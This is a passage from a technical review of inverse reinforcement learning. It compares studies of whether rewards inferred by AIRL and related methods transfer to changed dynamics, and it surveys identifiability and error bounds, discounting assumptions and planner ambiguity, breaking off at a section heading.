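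*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces h(s′) with its average over the possible next states, computed from a learned model of the dynamics. The paper tests this change on simulated robots with random noise added to the environment. With 10 expert demonstrations on a two-legged walker, the new method scored 2,509, compared with 1,171 for AIRL and 3,109 for the expert. With 1,000 demonstrations, the new method scored 3,498 and AIRL scored 3,051.

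These scores measure imitation in the environment where the expert acted, so they do not show that the reward transfers. Part of the gain comes from training in the learned model, which AIRL does not do. The method's reward term may also depend on the action. Averaging over next states makes an exact fit possible but leaves one free number per state.

### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned 1 for taking any action in one state and nothing elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state, and a shaped version of it when the learned reward could also depend on the action. They then drew new transition probabilities and retrained an agent on each learned reward. The agent trained on the state-only reward performed optimally,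 while the other did only slightly better than acting at random.

Their next test used a point that moves through a small maze to a goal. During the demonstrations, the point had to go left around a wall. In the new maze, the wall blocked that path, and the point had to go right. Only agents retrained on a state-only reward from AIRL reached the goal consistently. Agents retrained on a state-action reward headed for the old path.

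In the hardest test, the expert was a four-legged robot, called an ant, that ran forward. For the new environment, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores under the true reward over five runs. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) learns a policy but no reusable reward. GAN-GCL is an earlier design that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

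| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from GAN-GCL | −44.8 |
| Old GAIL policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

The ant trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs. The healthy ant had run sideways, so the new agent was not copying it, which is good evidence that the reward captured something about the goal. But the new agent scored only 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. This closes only about half of the gap between the old policy's score and 315.5. The abstract's claim that AIRL recovers rewards "robust to changes in dynamics" is therefore too strong for this robot.

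The GAN-GCL scores show that restricting a reward to the state is not enough by itself. Even when imitating the healthy ant, the method scored only 461, compared with the expert's 1,538. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the high variance from judging whole trajectories.

The robot tests also used a simple reward term for AIRL, a linear function of its inputs, while the shaping term was a small neural network. The linear form is similar to assuming that a reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the ant's forward speed is one of the inputs, a linear reward can exactly represent the goal of running forward, and it extends to postures that the healthy ant never took. Goals that are harder to express this way would be a more demanding test.

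The state-only restriction can hurt performance when the agent only needs to imitate. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward, about the same as the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward. The difference was much smaller on three other tasks. An observer may therefore have to choose between good imitation and transfer.

### A wrong reward or weak training

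The gap between 130.3 and 315.5 could arise because the inferred reward is wrong, or because it is right but harder to learn from. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) provides evidence that the training algorithm matters a great deal. Fu and colleagues trained their agents with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which is on-policy and so learns only from the current policy's experience. Arnob used soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy and can reuse old experience. SAC also adds an entropy bonus to whatever reward it receives.

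Trained on the true reward, Arnob's disabled ant averaged 1,089 over 10 runs, more than three times the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues obtained. Arnob took the environment from their work, but differences in software or run length could account for part of the gap. If the scores are comparable, TRPO limited Fu and colleagues' score more than the ant's body did. Comparing against an agent that has learned only part of the task cannot show whether the inferred reward would support excellent performance.

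Yet Arnob's own inferred reward failed on the disabled ant. In the maze, it led the agent to the goal, but results varied widely between runs. Arnob suspected poor exploration, because the new agent started from the old policy and seldom tried anything different. Results improved and became more consistent when each episode started from a state that a trained agent had reached within its first 100 steps. The inferred reward had not changed, so at least part of the earlier problem came from the retraining.

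Another of Arnob's experiments supports the same conclusion. The policy consisted of several small networks and a gating network that controlled how they were blended. The agent could learn the new maze when all the networks were free to change, but not when Arnob retrained only the gating network. An observer who saw only the failure might have attributed it to the reward.

For the ant, Arnob suggests that the particular leg lengths in the test may have favored the original method, but did not test this.

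*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates the two explanations more directly. The paper infers a reward with either SAC or proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, and then retrains a new agent with either one. It does this for three changes to the maze and two to the ant, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. There were five runs for each combination:

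| Algorithm used to infer the reward | Retrained with PPO | Retrained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Among the best in the original maze test | Best or near-best in all five tests, close to training on the true reward |
| SAC | Poor | Poor |

If an agent retrained with SAC on the inferred reward performs nearly as well as is possible with the true reward, the inferred reward must have been good enough for that environment. If an agent retrained with PPO on the same reward does worse, the problem is in the training. When the reward came from SAC, however, neither algorithm produced an agent that performed well, which suggests that the reward itself was flawed.

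The result also did not depend on exactly when the inference stopped. The maze rewards worked about equally well when it stopped at any of six points between 4 and 5 million steps, as did the ant rewards when it stopped between 9 and 10 million. The ant's reward was still changing after 4 million steps.

### Why the choice of algorithm might affect the reward

The table doesn't explain why SAC inferred worse rewards than PPO. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to SAC's entropy bonus. It derives an extra term in the inferred reward that depends on the expert's future action probabilities, and therefore on the old dynamics. But the derivation assumes that the expert has no entropy bonus while the observer models it as having one. The extra term cancels when both include the bonus, as in Fu and colleagues' proof. The derivation therefore describes the effect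 of a mismatch between the expert and the observer's model, and using SAC doesn't necessarily create that mismatch. The experts in *Rethinking*'s own imitation tests were SAC agents, so they had the bonus that the derivation assumes they lack.

Training AIRL with SAC is also likely to cause trouble because AIRL's training reward, f − log π(a|s), already includes an entropy bonus, and SAC adds a second one. Suppose the policy has come to match the expert, so that f − log π(a|s) is zero for every action. SAC then maximizes only its own bonus, which makes the policy more random. The policy moves away from the expert, and the classifier has to change f in response. Arnob's comparison on the ant fits this explanation, though it used only one random seed. SAC imitated the expert much better when it trained on the state-only reward term alone than on f − log π(a|s).

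Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, explain results on the same five tests differently. They argue that off-policy algorithms must correct for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the current one. The correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, which they say increases the variance and makes the inferred reward unstable. But the SAC update that Arnob gives contains no such ratio, so their argument does not show that SAC is unstable, though it may be for other reasons.

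Testing an off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help to decide between these accounts. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tried one, TD3, but its training signal faded during imitation. The experiments therefore support using PPO to infer the reward and SAC to retrain, but they don't establish which property of SAC causes the problem.

### The random-matrix argument

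Zhang and colleagues focus on the training algorithm because they believe they have ruled out the environment as a cause of failure. They argue that large environments almost always satisfy their condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P averages the transition probabilities over the expert's policy.

Zhang and colleagues treat an unknown environment as a random one. For each state, they draw a random positive number for every possible next state and divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With many states, every entry of the resulting transition matrix P is close to 1/|S|. If every entry were exactly 1/|S|, P − I would have one singular value of 0, and all the others would be 1. They prove that the random deviations change these values very little when |S| is large. Exactly one singular value of P − I is then near zero, so the rank is |S| − 1 and small errors cannot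 easily reduce it. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this result.

In real mazes and robotics tasks, however, an agent cannot jump from any state to almost any other. Consider an agent that moves left or right with equal probability along a corridor of 100 squares and stays where it is when it hits an end. The second-smallest singular value of its P − I is about 0.0005, not 1, so the matrix still has rank 99 but is very close to having rank 98. Zhang and colleagues do allow for obstacles, and in their simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers became wider.

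The random model also gives the agent almost no influence over its future, because every action can lead to nearly any state. With 2,500 states, the average value of the next state typically differs between two actions by only about 3% of the standard deviation of the values across states. A state-only reward affects behavior only through these differences, so an observer would need very precise action frequencies to recover it. The wide spread of next states that makes the reward hard to recover also makes the singular values of P − I large.

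The rank condition can hold when the reward is not identifiable, as with the tug and the two reefs, and it can fail when the reward is identifiable. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a three-state example in which the agent never leaves the first or third state, and moves from the second to each of the three with probability 1/3. Here P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, and the paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward.

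But these probabilities are averages over the agent's actions, and the answer depends on the probabilities for each action. Suppose the agent has three actions in the second state, each leading with certainty to a different state, and it chooses them equally often. All transitions are then deterministic and decomposability holds, so the observer can identify a state-only reward. If every action instead leads to a random state, P is the same, but the observer learns nothing from the agent's choices.

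So the random-matrix argument does not rule out the environment as a cause of failed transfer. A reward inferred with PPO worked in the experiments, and that result is instead the evidence that these particular mazes and ants allow transfer.

### Rewards that misjudge beginners

An inferred reward can also fail because it is accurate only for skilled behavior. By the end of training, AIRL's classifier is being trained to distinguish the expert from a policy that is nearly as good. A new agent starts out unskilled, and the classifier may no longer score unskilled behavior as bad.

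Luo, Cao and Yu demonstrated this with GAIL on HalfCheetah in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022). They saved the classifier every five rounds and tested each saved copy on behavior of varying quality from a separate training run. Early classifiers were better at recognizing poor behavior, and late ones were better at recognizing good behavior that fell slightly short of the expert's. The final classifier gave higher rewards to poor behavior than to good behavior, so an agent starting from scratch would have learned to prefer poor behavior. To reduce a similar problem in AIRL, Fu and colleagues had trained its classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

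Luo and colleagues average the rewards from all the saved classifiers. They also try to remove the old dynamics from the reward without restricting it to the state. Their method, DARL, encodes the state and the action separately and penalizes the encodings for carrying information about the next state. The classifier receives only the encodings.

They tested the rewards on four simulated robots with new values of gravity, from about half to nearly twice the normal strength. While a new agent trained on an inferred reward, they checked after each update whether its return under that reward and its return under the true one had moved in the same direction. The table gives the share of updates where this was the case:

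| Robot | DARL | State-only AIRL | State-action AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

We would expect a share of about 0.5 from a reward unrelated to the true one. On HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL misled the agent more often than it helped. Agents trained on DARL's reward earned returns close to those of agents trained on the true reward and did at least as well as the old GAIL policy. Agents trained on rewards from the other methods failed to learn.

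Both of DARL's changes seem to matter. In tests on HalfCheetah, the method without the information penalty worked under the original gravity but not when gravity changed, and saving fewer classifiers generally made the results worse. The penalty's strength needed careful tuning because too strong a penalty also removed useful information.

That sensitivity reflects a limit of the approach. In calm weather, the original skipper's location and action together determine where she goes next. Her true reward depends on both, so encodings that preserve it must also reveal the next state, which the penalty discourages. DARL replaces the state-only assumption with a preference for rewards that carry little information about where actions lead. Theorem 1 still applies, and nothing guarantees that the preferred reward is the true one.

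The agents also learned faster from DARL's reward than from the true reward, which suggests that the two differ by more than a constant. An inferred reward can therefore do well in a transfer test without being the expert's reward.

### Comparing the studies

The studies reach different verdicts on AIRL partly because they changed different things and trained their agents differently:

| Study | What changed | Result with the inferred reward |
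|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Maze wall, disabled legs | Reached the goal, but scored 130.3 on the ant against 315.5 with the true reward |
| Arnob | The same | Reached the goal with high variance, failed on the ant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three mazes, disabled or longer legs | Close to the true reward when PPO inferred the reward and SAC retrained the agent |
| Luo and colleagues | Gravity, four robots | State-only AIRL failed, DARL came close to the true reward |

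The ant results of Fu and colleagues, Arnob, and Zhang and colleagues are the easiest to compare, because all of them disabled the ant's legs in the same way. Some retrained agents failed, while others performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, so the failures do not show that a state-only reward is wrong for this task.

In the gravity tests, Luo and colleagues used the classifier from the end of training for AIRL but averaged about 100 classifiers for DARL. Averaging AIRL's classifiers too would show how much of AIRL's failure came from forgetting and how much from the state-only restriction.

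### States the expert never visited

Even with good training, an inferred reward can be wrong in states where the observer has little evidence. The identification theorems assume that the observer knows the expert's policy in every state, but AIRL learns only from states that the expert or the imitating policy visited.

The evidence is also biased in states that only the imitating policy visited. Suppose the fishing is as good in a lagoon as at the reef, but the skipper's demonstrations never include the lagoon because the reef is closer. Every recorded day in the lagoon then comes from the imitating policy. The classifier learns that lagoon days are not the expert's and lowers f there, which can make the lagoon look bad although the skipper would enjoy it. If the reef later closes, a new agent trained on this reward may stay in the harbor instead of trying the lagoon.

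Changing the environment makes this more likely, since it often forces the agent into unfamiliar states. A crawling ant takes postures that a running ant never does. The reward for those postures depends on how the learned function extrapolates, and a neural network may extrapolate very differently from a linear function.

When a transfer test fails, a comparison can show whether the inferred reward or the training is at fault. Researchers compute how much inferred reward the new agent earns in the new environment, and how much an agent trained on the true reward earns there. If the agent trained on the true reward earns more, the new agent has not learned to maximize the inferred reward, so the training is at fault. If the new agent earns more inferred reward but less true reward, the inferred reward is wrong.

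For the skipper in winter, starting from the harbor, the agent that ignores fuel costs earns 4.74 in inferred reward and the agent that stays there earns 0. Their true rewards are −0.53 and 0, so the inferred reward ranks the worse agent higher, and better training on it would not help.

To find out why the inferred reward is wrong, researchers can add demonstrations in the original environment that start from states the expert had not visited. If the reward inferred with these additions transfers, the original demonstrations provided too little data. If it still fails after the researchers have seen the expert's choices in every state, more demonstrations in that environment will not help, and they need a different environment or a better assumption about the reward.

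## What imperfect data and wrong assumptions do to the guarantees

The rank test for two environments assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies and the dynamics exactly. Estimates from real records contain errors, and these errors affect the result more when the two environments are almost the same.

### Nearly singular equations

Suppose the observer has watched the skipper in calm weather at γ = 0.9 and can next watch her in one of two environments, both of which pass the rank test. The first has the current, which swaps the effects of her two actions. The second has slightly rough water, where 95% of crossings succeed and the rest leave the boat where it was.

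In the rough water, she sails from the harbor on 58.4% of days, while the false reward with free trips out predicts 58.6%. An observer would need to count about 260,000 days in the harbor, or more than 700 years, before this gap reached two standard errors. In the current, the corresponding figures are 19% and 46%, so a few weeks are enough to tell the two rewards apart by the same standard.

Cao and colleagues point out in Remark 4 that errors in the estimated policies and dynamics are inevitable, so the observer often needs equations that are both solvable and well conditioned. Solving the equations reverses the stretching that the singular values measure, so it divides the error in each direction by the singular value for that direction. In the rough water, the smallest singular value apart from the one that is always zero is 0.0034, so an error in the data can grow by a factor of almost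 300.

Rare actions make this worse, because the equations use the logarithms of the action probabilities. The skipper leaves the reef on 3.4% of calm days. After 1,000 days at the reef, an observer's estimate of this frequency would typically be off by about 17% of its value, an error of 0.17 in the logarithm.

### A margin for errors in the dynamics

Errors in the dynamics can also make the rank test give the wrong result. A tug tows the earlier skipper with γ = 0.95 home on one night in 19, and her behavior adds nothing to the calm-weather record. If the observer estimates the chance of a tow as one in 20, the estimated matrix passes the rank test, and the equations have a single solution, in which the reef and the harbor have equal value. The reward computed from that solution is only her policy restated. Every estimate other than one in 19 leads to this same false reward.

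Rolland and colleagues provide a safeguard in Theorem 8. Suppose each estimated table of next-state probabilities differs from the true one by at most ε, measured by the most that the difference can stretch any vector. The observer computes σ, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. The true matrix is certain to pass the rank test if

σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

where |A| is the number of actions. (The theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values.) The proof relies on Weyl's inequality, which says that adding an error matrix changes each singular value by at most the most that the error can stretch a vector. The right side of the condition is an upper limit on that stretching, so a larger σ cannot be the result of error alone.

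Theorem 9 shows how much data this requires. With N recorded transitions for each action, spread evenly over the |S| states, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε ≤ |S| √(log(|S||A|/δ) / 2N) + 2(|S| + 1) log(|S||A|/δ) / 3N

For large N the first term dominates, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The table applies both theorems to the skipper, with δ = 0.05 for each environment. The last row shows what the observer infers about her outbound fuel cost, which is really 1, if the assumed chance of crossing in the second environment is wrong by one percentage point:

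| | Current | Rough water |
|---|---|---|
| Second-smallest singular value | 0.2 | 0.0034 |
| Largest singular value divided by it | 10 | 770 |
| Largest ε that Theorem 8 allows | 0.11 | 0.0019 |
| Transitions per action, by Theorem 9 | 860 | 2.4 million |
| Inferred outbound fuel cost | 1.00 | 0.76 or 1.35 |

In the rough water, the observer infers a cost of 0.76 by assuming that 94% of crossings succeed and 1.35 by assuming 96%.

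The margin is conservative. When both experts have the same γ, Theorem 8 never allows an ε above (1 − γ)/γ, however different the environments are. This limit is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.01 at γ = 0.99. It comes from a direction that raises all the values by the same amount, but errors in the dynamics cannot affect that direction because estimated probabilities still add up to 1.

Theorem 8 does not cover errors in the policies, but Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee that does, for known dynamics and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The guarantee applies only when the demonstrations contain enough information about every part of the reward that the available environments can reveal, including the least-tested part. The amount required can grow with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration. They call this requirement conservative, and their method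 worked well in tests with much less initial data.

### A reversed reward that almost fits

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly a reward can transfer when the observer relies on the rank test alone. In their two-state example, the agent earns 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The two environments together pass the rank test for every β above zero.

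The reversed reward, which penalizes state 1, fits the first record perfectly, because the agent has no influence in that environment and chooses both actions equally often. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it also nearly fits the second. In state 0, the agent would choose the special action on 49.8% of steps under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed reward.

In a third environment, one action moves the agent from state 0 to state 1 for good, and the other keeps it in state 0. The expert moves on 79% of steps, while an agent trained on the reversed reward moves on 4%. Its loss is about 4.81 in discounted reward, including the entropy bonus. (The paper prints the third environment with the two states exchanged in one place, but the reported loss matches the version given here.)

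Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with the principal angles between the two experts' spaces of undetectable reward changes. These angles measure how closely the spaces line up. The first angle is always zero because both spaces include constant shifts of the reward. The rank condition requires the second angle to be above zero, but its size also matters.

For the skipper, the candidate lines for calm weather and the current cross at 84°, while the lines for calm weather and the rough water cross at 0.15°. If the observer knows only that the true reward lies within a distance e of both lines, the reward can be up to 1.5e from the crossing point in the first case and about 770e in the second.

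Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use these angles to prove two guarantees for approximate transfer. If at least two experts act under sufficiently different dynamics, an agent that optimizes a reward under which all of them are nearly optimal loses at most a chosen amount of the true reward under any dynamics. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics. How closely the reward must fit the experts depends on the angles and the loss the observer will accept. They also give an algorithm that finds such a reward from recorded behavior with high probability.

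### How far apart two rewards can be

The guarantee for small changes seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's worst-case result, in which a perfectly fitting reward fails completely after a tiny change in the dynamics or the discount factor.

Measuring how wrong a reward is requires a distance that ignores differences with no effect on decisions. Subtracting one reward from another doesn't work, because the result can be large for a reward and its double, which rank all policies the same way, and is small for a tiny reward and its negative, even though they rank all policies in opposite ways.

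STARC (standardized reward comparison) measures the distance between two rewards. It first replaces each reward with the one that has the smallest sum of squares among all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. It then divides each result by its length, so that scale doesn't matter, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the two. The STARC distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. It depends on the environment and discount factor with which the observer plans to use the reward.

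Skalse and Abate prove that this distance limits the loss from using the wrong reward. If the observer switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as the old one, the loss in true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. They also prove a bound in the other direction, so a large distance means that some switch of this kind causes a large loss.

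The three-state environment shows how a tiny change can lead to a distance of 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for going left in S, which always leads to A, and 0 for going right, which leads to B. A false reward could also give 1 when left leads to A but give −3,000 when left leads to B. The expert's behavior cannot rule out this false reward, because left has never led to B. If left instead leads to B once in 1,000 times, then under the false reward left is worth 0.999 − 3 = −2.001, while right is still worth 0. The false reward now ranks every policy in the opposite order from the true one.

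A small change in γ can do the same. Suppose the true reward is shaped with a potential of 303 at B and 0 elsewhere, using γ = 0.9. If γ then falls to 0.899, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and going right appears to be worth 0.001 × 303/0.101 = 3, compared with 1 for going left.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both examples use false rewards hundreds or thousands of times larger than the true one. If the observer knows that no reward exceeds 10 in absolute value, the one-in-1,000 slip can lower the apparent value of left by only a few hundredths. With the same bound, the potential at B in the second example could be at most about 11, so going right would appear to be worth only 0.11. The expert would still prefer left in both cases.

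Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume such a limit, because they consider only a bounded set of rewards. The two papers also differ in other ways:

| | Skalse and Abate | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward can depend on | State, action and next state | State and action |
| Size of the rewards | Unlimited | Bounded |
| Experts | One | One for small changes, two or more for any change |
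| How they measure error | Relative to the range of possible returns | In discounted reward |
| What changes | Dynamics or discount factor | Dynamics |

The results therefore don't contradict each other. For small changes, the most important difference is the limit on size. Restricting the reward to states and actions is not enough, since a state-action table shaped with a potential of 1,000 also fails after a change of about one in 900. For larger changes, the number of experts and the form of the reward matter more. Two experts may determine a state-action reward but leave a next-state reward open to S′-redistribution.

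The measure of error matters when the rewards are very small. Skalse and Abate prove that under any model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward at the maximum STARC distance from the true one. Suppose all the skipper's rewards were a thousandth of their usual size. She would choose almost at random, and so would a skipper with the opposite rewards. Mistaking one for the other is the worst possible error on the STARC scale, but it loses very little reward in absolute terms. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof applies only to rewards close to zero, and suggest excluding these by setting a minimum reward size.

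An observer can usually justify some limit on the size of the rewards. For example, the observer can reasonably assume that no mishap is 3,000 times as bad for the skipper as a crossing. But the guarantee depends on the limit being correct. For a surgeon or a pilot, a rare outcome may be thousands of times worse than an ordinary delay, and a record of behavior in settings where that outcome was impossible cannot show how much the expert cares about avoiding it.

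### Wrong dynamics, discount factors and randomness

The observer may also be wrong about the environment where the expert acted. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed dynamics or discount factor are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

To see why, take two rewards that produce the same behavior in the expert's actual environment but are at distance 1 in the environment where the observer wants to use them. The observer sees the same record whichever reward the expert has, and so infers the same reward. That reward cannot be closer than 0.5 to both, since the two would then be less than 1 apart. This is again a worst case that allows rewards of any size. The table of the skipper's fuel costs gives a better idea of what ordinary errors do. A mistake of one percentage point in the dynamics had almost no effect with the current and a large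 effect with the rough water.

The effect of other mistakes about the expert depends on the model. An observer who assumes the wrong λ for an entropy-regularized expert gets only the scale of the reward wrong. Skalse and Abate show that, under this model, no other kind of mistake is guaranteed to leave the ranking of all policies right. Assuming a strictly optimal expert is riskier, because any mistake about the expert can then make the ranking wrong.

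The model in which the expert values actions as if all later choices were optimal is less sensitive to wrong assumptions when the observer needs only the best policy for the observed environment. It still gives that policy when the expert's action probabilities don't follow the exponential rule, as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best actions are the most likely.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a milder conclusion for slightly suboptimal experts, as do Villin and colleagues. Their guarantees still hold, but with an extra error term, which Villin and colleagues show is proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. Both papers limit the size of the reward, so their results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's worst cases. The extra term would be large for an expert who makes large, systematic mistakes.

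### Unknown discount factors

If the observer doesn't know the skipper's discount factor γ, but it is the same in every environment, data from more environments can identify it. On their own, the records from calm weather and the current fit any γ above zero. With γ = 0.8, for example, the observer infers fuel costs of 0.95 for the trip out and 0.87 for the trip home, and a value of 1.18 for a day's fishing. This false reward reproduces both policies exactly.

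In the environment where a tug decides the boat's location by coin toss, her choices depend only on today's reward, so data from it can settle the question. The false reward predicts that she sails on 27.9% of harbor days there, while the true rate is 26.9%. Only γ = 0.9 fits all three records. However, the observer would need about 8,000 harbor days under the tug to detect this gap at two standard errors.

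Yao and colleagues study the harder case where each expert has a different unknown discount factor. In a toy domain, they found that about 40% of the feasible rewards (those that explain the experts' behavior) generalized badly. A good fit to several experts is therefore weak evidence for a reward if the observer was free to choose the discount factors.

Adding experts in the same environment doesn't always help. In the earlier example, the observer mistakes the second skipper's γ of 0.5 for 0.6 and infers a false reward with fuel costs of 1.34 and 0.62. A third skipper with γ = 0.25 does not expose the mistake, because the false reward also fits her behavior exactly if the observer assumes her γ is 0.44.

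This happens because the environment is small. Each new skipper's behavior adds two independent equations, but she also adds two unknowns, her discount factor and the difference in value between reef and harbor. With 10 states and 5 actions, a new expert adds 50 equations but only 11 unknowns, so a false set of discount factors is much less likely to match the observed behavior. This is consistent with the experiments of Yao and colleagues.

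### Discounting that changes with delay

People may not have a discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence from the behavioral sciences that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting. A hyperbolic discounter might weight a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt), for some positive k. With such weights, a person's preferences can reverse as a date approaches. She may plan today to sail next Monday, then decide to stay in when Monday comes.

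*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* concludes that the behavior of agents who discount non-exponentially is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy. If an agent discounts exponentially and follows the assumed model, its behavior is at least enough to find the best policy in the observed environment.

An observer who ignores hyperbolic discounting can draw the wrong conclusions from behavior. In a common approximation to it, the skipper discounts with γ = 0.9 but also multiplies all rewards after today by 0.7. She doesn't expect to apply this extra factor tomorrow, so every day she overestimates how patient she will be. In calm weather she sails from the harbor on 49% of days instead of 59%.

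An observer who assumes ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9, and has records from calm weather and the current, finds exactly one reward that fits. It gives a day's fishing a value of 0.72 and a trip home a penalty of 1.26, although both numbers should be 1. The observer has mistaken her impatience for a weaker interest in fishing, and can't detect the error from the equations because they have a solution. Records from the tug's environment would barely help, because under the false reward she would sail on 26.6% of harbor days there, compared with the true figure of 26.9%.

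The observer could fit the factor of 0.7 as another unknown, and Skalse and Abate mention that Evans and colleagues inferred rewards for approximately hyperbolic agents in 2016. But even with a correct model, the observer must choose which reward-maximizing policy to recommend. On Sunday the skipper wants to sail the next day, but when Monday comes she wants to stay in, so the best policy for her depends on which day's preferences the observer follows.

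### When the way the agent plans is unknown

We can go further and assume nothing about how the agent turns its reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who has to infer both the reward and the "planner", a rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. Any reward can explain any behavior if we choose the planner freely. For the skipper, at least four explanations fit:

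| Her reward | How she plans |
|---|---|
| The true reward | She maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus |
| The true reward with every sign reversed | She tries to collect as little reward as possible, with the same randomness |
| A reward that restates her policy | She considers only the current day |
| Zero everywhere | She follows a fixed set of habits |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't rule out the second and fourth explanations by preferring simpler ones, even though both seem absurd. The shortest program that describes the true planner and the true reward produces the policy when run, so a few extra lines turn it into a program for an agent that follows that policy and has no reward. The false explanation is therefore never much more complex than the true one, and it may be simpler because it doesn't have to separate what the agent wants from its mistakes. Skalse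 and Abate summarize the result by saying that a preference for joint simplicity always allows degenerate solutions.

Varied environments can rule out the third explanation if each state and action must have the same reward in every environment, because a skipper who considers only one day at a time would then behave the same way in calm weather and in the current. But if the observer counts the weather and the current as part of the state, a reward that restates the policy can again fit every record.

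No environment can rule out the second explanation, because reversing both the reward and the aim leaves every choice unchanged under any dynamics and discount factor. The fourth also remains possible, because the observer can add a new set of habits for each new environment. In the program version, the habits come from a calculation that responds to the dynamics exactly as the skipper does.

How much this matters depends on what the inference is for. The first and second explanations predict the same behavior in every environment, so an observer who only wants to predict what the skipper will do can use either. An observer who wants to help her has to choose between them, because the second implies that she would be better off if someone kept her away from the reef.

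The identification theorems consider only one kind of planner rather than every possible one, and under that assumption the reversed reward can be ruled out once the agent has enough influence over its situation. The assumption relies on outside knowledge about agents, such as the belief that people generally try to get what they want, which the record of behavior cannot supply. The assumed planner also needs to be roughly right. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with several models of human irrationality. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

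Another reply is to learn the planner separately. The observer could first watch people in tasks where the reward is known, such as a game with cash prizes, to learn what mistakes they make, and then use that model to infer unknown rewards in other tasks. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tested learning the planner and the reward in two steps and found significant practical challenges. The approach also assumes that people care about the prizes as much as the observer thinks, and that they make the same kinds of mistakes in tasks without prizes.

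## Evidence from people and trained models whose true reward is unknown

Researchers can compare an inferred reward with the true one in a simulation, but not for a phone customer, whose true reward nobody knows. For a trained AI system, they can make only a partial comparison, because the system may pursue something other than the reward its developers used in training. Studies of such agents depend on assumptions about the reward and on whatever variation the agents happened to encounter.

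### Fixing one payoff

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models usually assume a value for the reward of one action in every state. This supplies the one number per state that Theorem 1 leaves free. Rawat and Rust point out that the number of unknown rewards then equals the number of independent action frequencies. Exactly one reward fits each record, so no record can be used to refute the assumption. They call the assumption "far from innocuous". Setting the skipper's reward for staying to zero led us to a wrong prediction for winter.

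The assumption is easier to believe when the action is to leave for good. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serial fiction in paid episodes. The study assumes that a reader who quits gets a reward of 0 and nothing afterwards, so quitting always has an action value of 0. The policy equation then gives the value of carrying on directly from how often readers quit:

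v(s) = −λ log π(quit|s)

Suppose a serial alternates between weak and strong episodes, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. A reader quits 5% of the time before a weak episode and 1% of the time before a strong one, so v is 3.00 before a weak episode and 4.61 before a strong one. Theorem 1 then gives a reward of −1.20 for reading a weak episode and 1.90 for reading a strong one, so she reads the weak episodes to get to the strong ones.

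But perhaps she feels regret equal to a reward of −1 when she quits just before a strong episode. The same quitting rates then imply rewards of −0.30 and 0.90. If every episode were weak, she would quit before 71% of them under the first pair of rewards and 34% under the second.

Lee and colleagues used AIRL to infer rewards from the text of the chapters, then computed how readers would respond to other prices. They concluded that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. That conclusion depends on the estimate of how much readers dislike weak episodes, which depends partly on the assumption about quitting.

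### Inferring the discount factor

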